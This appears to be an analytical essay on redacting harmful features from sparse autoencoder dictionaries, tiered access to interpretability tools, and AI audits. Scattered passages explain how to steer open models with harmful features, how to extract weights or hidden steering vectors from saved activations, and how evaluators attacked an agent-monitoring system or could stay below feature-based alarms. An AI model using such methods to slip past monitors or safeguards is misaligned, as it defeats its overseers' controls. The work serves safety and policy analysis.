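At most 3.5% of the 70B dictionary was harmful. Goodfire trained its Llama dictionaries on the same collection of chats, so the harmful share may have been similar in the smaller one. If so, at least 26.5 of the 30 percentage points removed from the smaller dictionary were dead features. This is a guess, because the two dictionaries could differ in other ways, but it explains the gap better than the smaller dictionary having nine times the share of harmful features.

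The number of features that a developer removes as dead also depends on the text used to look for them. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in pieces of 256 tokens, through an SAE with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features never activated. With pieces of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% never activated. With text from The Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%, even in 256-token pieces.

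A dictionary's training data also affects how useful its features are. When Goodfire mixed web text and other material into its chat data, it got far more dead and very rare features, perhaps because each feature came up less often during training. It preferred the chat-only version, whose features were more useful for steering a chatbot.

This choice of data also explains the harmful features, most of which reflected graphic descriptions of crime in the chats. So Goodfire was mainly moderating offensive content, a more modest aim than preventing a catastrophe. A developer could instead clean the text before training the dictionary, so that it never learned such features. That would save the work of deleting them, but researchers still couldn't study them.

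In January 2025 Goodfire made both dictionaries available for download. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* gives the layer each one covers (19 in the small model and 50 in the large one) but does not mention the removals. The download page for the larger dictionary mentions the removal of "toxic features" in one sentence and explains how safety researchers can request them. It also shows that Goodfire offered the labels only through Ember, its online service. Since the download contains vectors without labels, Goodfire must have removed features from it by deleting or blanking their vectors.

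People who use the dictionary can't tell which gaps Goodfire created. Feature numbers on Neuronpedia go up to at least 65,279, so 3.5% would be about 2,300 features or more. The pages for features 978 and 44,478 show no label and no activity, without explanation. Each feature could be dead, blanked by Goodfire, or working but inactive in Neuronpedia's sample of 10,000 prompts (about 1.3 million tokens). About half of samples that size would miss a feature that fires once in 2 million tokens.

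### What a good filter does to 100,000 features

Goodfire gave no breakdown, so this example uses invented numbers to show how a filter's mistakes add up. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 working features, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful features and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 950 harmful features, miss 50, and flag 4,950 harmless ones. Only 16% of the 5,900 flagged features would be harmful.

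If the developer deletes everything the filter flags and announces that it has removed 5.9% of its features, that figure is almost six times the true share of harmful features, even with no dead features in the count.

Reviewing the 5,900 flagged features at one minute each would take 98 hours. If the reviewers correctly restored nine out of ten of the harmless ones, they would save 4,455 and leave 495 deleted by mistake. But if they also wrongly restored 5% of the harmful ones, about 48 would return to the release, nearly doubling the number of harmful features in it from 50 to about 98. A stricter filter that caught 99% of the harmful features and wrongly flagged 15% of the rest would miss only 10 harmful features, but it would flag 14,850 harmless ones.

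How much the 50 missed features matter depends on the harm that removal is meant to prevent. Missing 50 among more than 94,000 is a good result for keeping vile descriptions off a public website, but one missed feature may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model toward a particular behaviour. Some of the 50 would be hard to find until someone writes better labels for them, because a label too vague for the filter is usually too vague for a search as well.

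A filter looking for violence, drugs and sex would probably wrongly flag harmless features about surgery, pharmacology, military history and sex education more often than harmless features about gardening. Medical and legal researchers would therefore lose more of the features they need than the overall rate suggests.

### What honest users lose

A deleted feature is still in the model. Only its description in the dictionary has gone, and the activity it accounted for has to go somewhere. Goodfire writes the activity at a layer as

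x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the SAE's approximation and ε is the error, meaning everything the SAE failed to capture. If feature k has strength f_k and direction d_k, deleting it changes the two parts to

x̂′ = x̂ − f_k·d_k

ε′ = ε + f_k·d_k

The total is unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. The feature's contribution has moved from the part researchers can read to the part they can't.

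The loss is greatest on the subjects that the developer removed. Suppose that an SAE normally leaves 30% of the activity unexplained, and that features for violent crime account for another 25% on passages about stabbings. After the developer deletes those features, about 55% of the activity on these passages is unexplained. If one passage in a thousand is about a stabbing, the average over all text rises only from 30% to about 30.03%. The usual measures of an SAE's quality would hardly register the change, while a researcher studying how the model handles violence would have lost more than a third of what the dictionary used to explain on these passages. (These figures are also invented.)

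Deleting harmful features also removes a way to make the model safer. When Goodfire steers a model, it changes the features and adds the reconstruction error back unchanged. A deleted feature's contribution becomes part of that error, so it reaches the later layers at full strength and nobody can use the dictionary to turn it down. Goodfire said it hoped its dictionaries would help strengthen safeguards against jailbreaks, and harmful features are especially valuable for that.

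Incomplete deletion may hurt defenders more than attackers. Goodfire often found "echo" features, which respond to similar inputs. Amplifying one was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing the behaviour frequently took several. If a filter removes one echo and misses another, the remaining one may be enough to produce the behaviour but not to prevent it. Goodfire noticed this pattern while experimenting with its tool and did not publish measurements, so it is unclear how often it happens.

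Gaps can also mislead an auditor, who might search a redacted dictionary for a weapons feature, find nothing, and conclude that the model has no such concept when the developer had removed the feature from the dictionary. A developer could prevent this by publishing how many features it removed in each category and, separately, how many were dead. These counts would be of almost no use to an attacker. Goodfire's combined percentages are more than most developers have offered, but they don't show whether a missing feature was removed or dead.

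### Why removal from an open model is only partial

Developers can remove features from their own files, but they can't control what other people do with an open-weight model, and others have already been working with the weights.

Outsiders can label features that a developer releases without labels. Goodfire had offered the labels for its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary only through its own service. In November 2025, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced a page for each feature of that dictionary, with labels Neuronpedia had generated using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. The labels, such as "release of versions and dates", are free to download. Later that month, Neuronpedia also let people steer the model with the features. Goodfire deprecated its own demonstration site and API in February 2026.

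Neuronpedia could label only the features that Goodfire had released, so deleting the vectors kept the removed features out of Neuronpedia's copy. Keeping the labels in-house did not keep them from the public for long. Deleting vectors is therefore a stronger form of redaction than withholding labels, but only for that one dictionary.

Outsiders can also train their own dictionaries. Neuronpedia lists SAEs that individual researchers have made for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Olmo 3 models. Goodfire removed 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, but Neuronpedia also hosts another researcher's SAEs for seven layers of that model. Paulo and colleagues had published labels for their own SAEs of the same model in 2024. Their paper's impact statement mentions "many potential societal consequences" without naming any.

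Separately trained dictionaries don't learn identical features, so another dictionary may lack an exact match for a feature that Goodfire deleted, or it may contain a better version. Other developers don't have to follow Goodfire's standards, and a person looking for a harmful feature can turn to whichever developer removed the least.

Neurons are part of a model's weights, so nobody can redact them once the model is public. Neuronpedia's page for Llama 3.3 70B lists its neurons alongside Goodfire's SAE. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for neurons scored significantly worse than labels for SAE features, even when they counted only the most active neurons at each token, so neurons are harder to find by searching labels. Once someone has found the right neuron, it may steer a model nearly as well as an SAE feature, since Shone and Dunlap steered models with neurons about as successfully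 as with methods that need training.

Natural language autoencoders write a new description of each activation, so there is no list of features to review or remove. A company that ran one on its own servers could filter the text it produced, as Goodfire filtered chats, but the filter would not affect anyone who had downloaded the autoencoder. Anthropic has released one for Llama 3.3 70B, the same model that Goodfire's redacted dictionary describes.

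All these routes require the model's weights or activations, so the developer of a closed model can hide a label and be fairly sure that nobody outside will reproduce it. For an open model, redaction mainly makes labels less convenient to get and keeps offensive text off the developer's own site. A company can reasonably want that, especially when the examples come from real people's conversations, but redaction is a weak defence against someone willing to spend a weekend reproducing the labels.

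### What a label costs

Hiding a dictionary's labels is less effective if outsiders can afford to make their own, and labelling became much cheaper in 2024. In July of that year EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source AI tools, estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its new procedure would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the saving came from cheaper ways of testing the labels.

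Paulo and colleagues, who built on that work, estimated that writing labels alone costs $200 per million features. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 40 short examples for each feature it labelled.

Current prices can be estimated from the length of the text that a model has to read and write. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper from Apple, measured a common labelling method at about 1,007 tokens of input and 30 of output per feature. At Google's 2026 prices, its Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model would charge

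1,007 × $0.25/1,000,000 + 30 × $1.50/1,000,000 ≈ $0.0003

per label, or about $300 per million. The same sum with other models gives the last two figures in the table. The price of the oldest Gemini model comes from the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite API Pricing Calculator*, which checked it in July 2026.

| Price from | Model writing the labels | Cost per million labels | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
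| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | $160 | EleutherAI |
| July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $3,400 | EleutherAI |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | $200 | Paulo and colleagues |
| 2025 | GPT-4o mini | $169 | *Semantic Regexes* |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | $2,818 | *Semantic Regexes* |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $297 | calculated from Google's prices |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $377 | calculated from Google's prices |
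| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $113 | calculated from the calculator's price |

The price of a basic label has barely changed since 2024. Google charges half as much for the two newer models when customers can wait for the results. But it bills reasoning as output, so if Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reasoned for 500 tokens before writing each label, the cost would rise to about $1,050 per million labels.

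At these rates, labelling all of Goodfire's 65,000 or so features for Llama 3.3 70B would cost between $7 and $25. Even the roughly 12 million working features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $3,600 to label with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Outsiders can't label them because only Anthropic has the vectors and activations.

These estimates exclude the cost of running the studied model to collect the examples. This cost is small for an 8-billion-parameter model but considerable for one the size of DeepSeek R1, which is why Goodfire's published examples for R1 were so useful.

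Testing labels costs about 30 times as much as writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimated that checking labels on 100 passages per feature, by asking a model which passages should activate the feature, would cost $588 per 100,000 features with the Llama labeller. Writing those labels costs $20. An outsider who wants a rough list can skip the tests, but a developer deciding which features to delete can't safely do so, because its filter depends on the labels being right. The tests would cost about $400 for a dictionary the size of Goodfire's, so expense is a poor reason for filtering on untested labels.

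## Giving different people different levels of access

A redacted dictionary is the same for everyone who downloads it. When Goodfire removed harmful features from its Llama dictionaries, safety researchers lost them along with everybody else. Tiered access, which means giving different groups different parts of the same material, is an attempt to avoid that. The tiers that developers use or researchers have proposed run from wide to narrow:

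1. A public browser, where anyone can read labels and examples without having the model's weights.
2. A hosted service, where people run and steer the model on a company's servers while the company filters the features, the inputs and the outputs.
3. Release on request, where researchers apply for material that the developer keeps from the public.
4. Access for outside evaluators, who work with the developer's own systems under contract.
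5. Internal use only.

### Lending a tool instead of handing over a file

The theory behind tiered access is older than large feature dictionaries. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers worried about misuse were too focused on which information to publish or withhold. Model weights are information, but they are also a tool, and a developer can let people use a tool in limited ways without handing it over.

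A developer that gives people different levels of access needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who can use the system and for what. Some are built into the model, such as leaving a dangerous skill out of its training. Others are procedures, such as vetting users, capping their queries and closing the accounts of people who break the rules. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the system, or building a copy of it, to escape the use controls. Both kinds are much easier to enforce when the system runs on the developer's servers than when it runs on a user's computer.

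Shevlane thinks selective publication works for plain facts, such as how many warheads a country has, because a government can reveal one fact and keep another secret. It works badly for software and instructions, because anyone who can use them well can also misuse them. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that often gave offensive answers. Microsoft researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People couldn't use the model without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Developers also can't take published information back or stop people from passing it on.

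A feature dictionary contains both tools and facts. The decoder vectors of an open-weight model are like DialoGPT in that whoever has them can steer the model toward any end. A label for a closed-weight model is closer to a plain fact, because readers don't have the weights to apply it to. The developer of a closed model can therefore publish labels and decide separately who gets to steer.

Shevlane also suggested ways for outsiders to study the internals of a private model. Researchers could send the developer a program that automates an interpretability analysis, which the developer would run before returning the results. Alternatively, approved researchers could use a cloud interface with deeper access, after agreeing not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He left open how deep this access could safely go, including whether it could extend to individual neurons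 or only to the activity of whole layers.

### Browsers and borrowed machines

Neuronpedia, a public browser for feature labels, also has an API for Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. The API accepts a user's own text and returns the features that fire most strongly on it, so people who can't run a 70-billion-parameter model can still test the labels on their own examples.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research computing project backed by the US National Science Foundation, goes further and runs complete experiments for researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues explain why they built it in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024). They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Much better open models were available, but running a model with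 530 billion parameters takes a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over many devices.

With NDIF, a researcher writes an experiment using a Python package called NNsight. NNsight records the experiment as a graph instead of running the code line by line. The graph specifies the values to read from the model, the calculations to perform on them and the values to write back. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server runs the model, carries out the researcher's operations at the marked points and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Many researchers share the same copy of the model, which keeps the cost down.

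In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in a middle layer to 10 at the last token. The model then produces a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The code takes three lines. Since NNsight accepts almost any calculation, a researcher could also add an SAE's encoder to the experiment and measure a feature's strength.

NDIF gives out free access keys, and its hosted models, which include DeepSeek-R1, are open to the public. The project's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a structured access interface because users never receive the weights. The interface does keep users from copying the weights, but anyone can download these models elsewhere, so NDIF is in effect lending computing power. NDIF is a working version of the central repository Shevlane imagined, but without the body that would decide who could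 use which capabilities.

Offering the same service for a closed model would be harder. Many steps inside a language model are matrix multiplications of the form y = W·x, where x is the list of numbers going in, W holds the weights and y is the list coming out. Suppose that x has n numbers and a researcher saves x and y at n sufficiently different tokens. Arranging the records as the columns of two tables, X and Y, gives

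W = Y·X⁻¹

and the researcher has that layer's weights without ever having downloaded them. An interface for a closed model would therefore have to restrict what users can save. Feature strengths and labels would give away far less than complete activations, so they may be a sensible thing for such an interface to return.

### Goodfire's service and its request route

Goodfire opened Ember, which it called the first hosted interpretability service, in December 2024. It named Haize Labs, the Japanese company Rakuten and the safety organisation Apollo Research among the early users. Users could find features by searching for a concept, by comparing two sets of examples, or by describing the behaviour they wanted and letting the service choose the features and their strengths. With the last option, called Auto Steer, users did not need to read feature labels.

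In one defensive demonstration, Goodfire's service turned up the model's refusal feature only when it detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Goodfire reported much greater resistance to jailbreaks with no loss of performance, whereas Microsoft's permanent steering toward refusal had made Phi-3 Mini less accurate. Steering only when a likely jailbreak is detected may account for the difference, though the two teams also used different models and tests.

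McGrath lists three safety measures for Ember:

- Feature moderation removed features for harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours.
- Input and output filtering meant that Goodfire monitored what users typed and what the model wrote, and blocked misuse.
- Controlled access let safety researchers ask for the removed features by email. Goodfire promised to evaluate these requests carefully.

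The first two measures back each other up. If the filter had missed one of several fraud features, a user might have found it and turned it up, but Goodfire could still have caught the resulting fraudulent email in the output. Output filtering would have helped less with a feature for secrecy or flattery, because a manipulative answer can consist entirely of acceptable sentences.

The email route was the only one of the three that gave anyone more access, and Goodfire described it in a sentence or two. McGrath and colleagues say that unmoderated SAEs are valuable for some research, and they invite safety researchers to write in. They don't define "safety researcher", so a doctoral student, a journalist and a tester at a rival company might all claim to be one. Goodfire set no deadline for replies, offered no appeal against a refusal, didn't say whether recipients may share what they get,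 and published no count of requests received or granted. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it handled requests well.

Applicants also had to ask for features without knowing what they were, because Goodfire published no list of the ones it had removed. Researchers could have used counts by category to judge whether it was worth applying. Publishing an annual count of requests and refusals would have taken Goodfire little effort and fitted McGrath's promise of "transparent communication about our safety measures".

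Shevlane accepts that arrangements like this concentrate power in developers, who may have commercial interests in the decision. But he doubts that publishing everything would spread that power, because each user would be free to use the technology as they liked and nobody would have a say in how others used it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set standards for access, including a minimum level for outside researchers who run interpretability tests.

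In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its research post saying that its "SAE demo interface and API have been deprecated." Companies usually call software deprecated when they no longer support it and don't want people to rely on it, sometimes before they switch it off. Goodfire gave no switch-off date. The notice covers the SAE service but not necessarily everything sold as Ember, which Goodfire described in April 2025 as a general-purpose platform for many AI models.

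When a company closes a hosted service, it loses the control over misuse that the service gave it. With Ember closed, Goodfire can no longer filter prompts, block features or see what people do, but its downloadable dictionaries are still in circulation. People can also still steer models on Neuronpedia, where Goodfire doesn't set the rules. The closure affects honest users too, because experiments that depended on Ember's labels are hard to repeat without them. The email address for requesting removed features is still on the page, under the notice, but nothing there indicates whether Goodfire still accepts requests.

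Shevlane counts the power to withdraw a capability as one of the main advantages of hosting. The closure of Goodfire's service shows that a company can use this power for any reason, including a change of business. Before closing a service, a company could protect researchers by depositing its features with another host on agreed terms of access.

### Why auditors want more than answers

An outside auditor has a stronger claim to see the restricted material than an ordinary researcher does, because other people rely on the auditor's conclusions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access into several kinds. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as certain activations. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights and the ability to train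 it further. Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation and internal test results.

Their main argument is that looking inside a model gives auditors a kind of evidence that its answers can't. A harmful answer shows that a failure exists, but no finite number of harmless answers can show that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the answers it gives to self-described conservatives and liberals. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can train a classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do this, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations that nobody tested.

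Casper and colleagues also want auditors to attack a model's internal activity directly, because some failures are easier to trigger that way than through a prompt. Steering with a harmful feature is one such attack, so auditors need the features that a filter removes.

The first opposing argument is that black-box access is more reliable. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it should be the minimum for any audit, since it gives concrete evidence about the specific system, works the same way for every kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. Its results also reflect how the system would behave in practice. Feature labels aren't guaranteed to do so, but a model's answers are less reliable when it detects signs of a test, so auditors do best to check the labels and answers against each other.

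Calls for audits often don't specify what kind of access auditors should have. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied the European Union on its draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

Developers worry most that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues propose three protections. Auditors could run any analysis through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites. And contracts and laws could bind them, as they bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors,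 since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reported in October that Sam Altman of OpenAI had backed the idea, but that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

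Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This was much more access than METR had in 2025, when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report using unpublished documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

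Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for its evaluators. At the lowest, where SecureBio starts, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they get more information and can publish without approval. METR has the highest level, with access like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

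The terms that NDTV lists put customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits, but don't mention features, dictionaries or labels. If Anthropic's risk teams use a feature browser, METR's employees would presumably have it too, including the labels and examples. It is less clear whether they would have the decoder vectors, because each one reveals the width of a layer, which is an architectural detail. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of its architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason.

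What METR could publish about a feature also has to be inferred. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists redaction categories such as customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details". A label like "scam emails" seems to fall outside all of them, so METR could probably report that Claude has such a feature and what happened when someone amplified it. Anthropic could require METR to remove any examples that come from customers' conversations.

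Evaluators' independence is a separate problem. According to NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and both companies choose who evaluates them. Tom's Hardware reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies, which removes one conflict of interest, but the companies still choose their evaluators.

Evaluators have also tested safeguards from the inside. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If a company used features to trigger alarms, evaluators could try to evade them in the same way, but they would need to know which features the company was monitoring.

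### One feature in two models

Suppose an open-weight model has a feature for scam emails like the one in Claude 3 Sonnet. The table is a worked example that assigns each part of the release to the widest access tier that seems reasonable. No developer has published a scheme like it.

| Part of the release | Open-weight model | Closed-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Public browser: anyone with the weights can write one for a fraction of a cent | Public browser: readers learn that the feature exists but can't use it |
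| Top-activating examples | Public browser, without names, addresses or telephone numbers: scam emails often contain real ones | The same for examples from public text; internal use only for customers' conversations |
| Scores | Public browser: readers need them to know how far to trust the label | Public browser: the reason is the same, although only insiders can check them |
| Encoder vector | Public download: defenders can build a detector from it | Outside evaluators, on the developer's machines: it does nothing without activations and reveals the layer's width |
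| Decoder vector | Public download: people can already remove the safeguards and ask for a scam email | Outside evaluators, on the developer's machines: they need it to test whether the safeguards hold under steering |
| Hosted steering | Hosted service that blocks this feature: the host should not write scams for people who lack the hardware | Vetted researchers, with filters on the output: the public has no other way to steer the model |
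| Alarm threshold, if the developer monitors the feature | Internal use by whoever hosts the model: it has no effect on downloaded copies | Outside evaluators: they can test the alarm, while scammers would learn how to stay below it |

The entries in the open-weight column depend on the feature's subject. Ordinary models already write convincing scam emails, so the decoder vector for a scam-email feature would add little to what people can do. If a feature concerned dangerous biology, and tests showed that steering with it produced answers people couldn't get by removing the safeguards, only vetted researchers should get the decoder vector. Sending it to them as a file would be risky, since any of them could pass it on to anyone who has the weights.

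The developer could instead keep the vector private and let those researchers steer a hosted copy of the model. Steering changes a layer's activity from h to h′ = h + α·d, where d is the vector and α is a strength the researchers choose. They can calculate h themselves because they have the weights, so if the service also showed them h′, they could subtract h and divide by α to get d. The service could safely show them the model's written answers, but not the steered activity that many of them would want to study.
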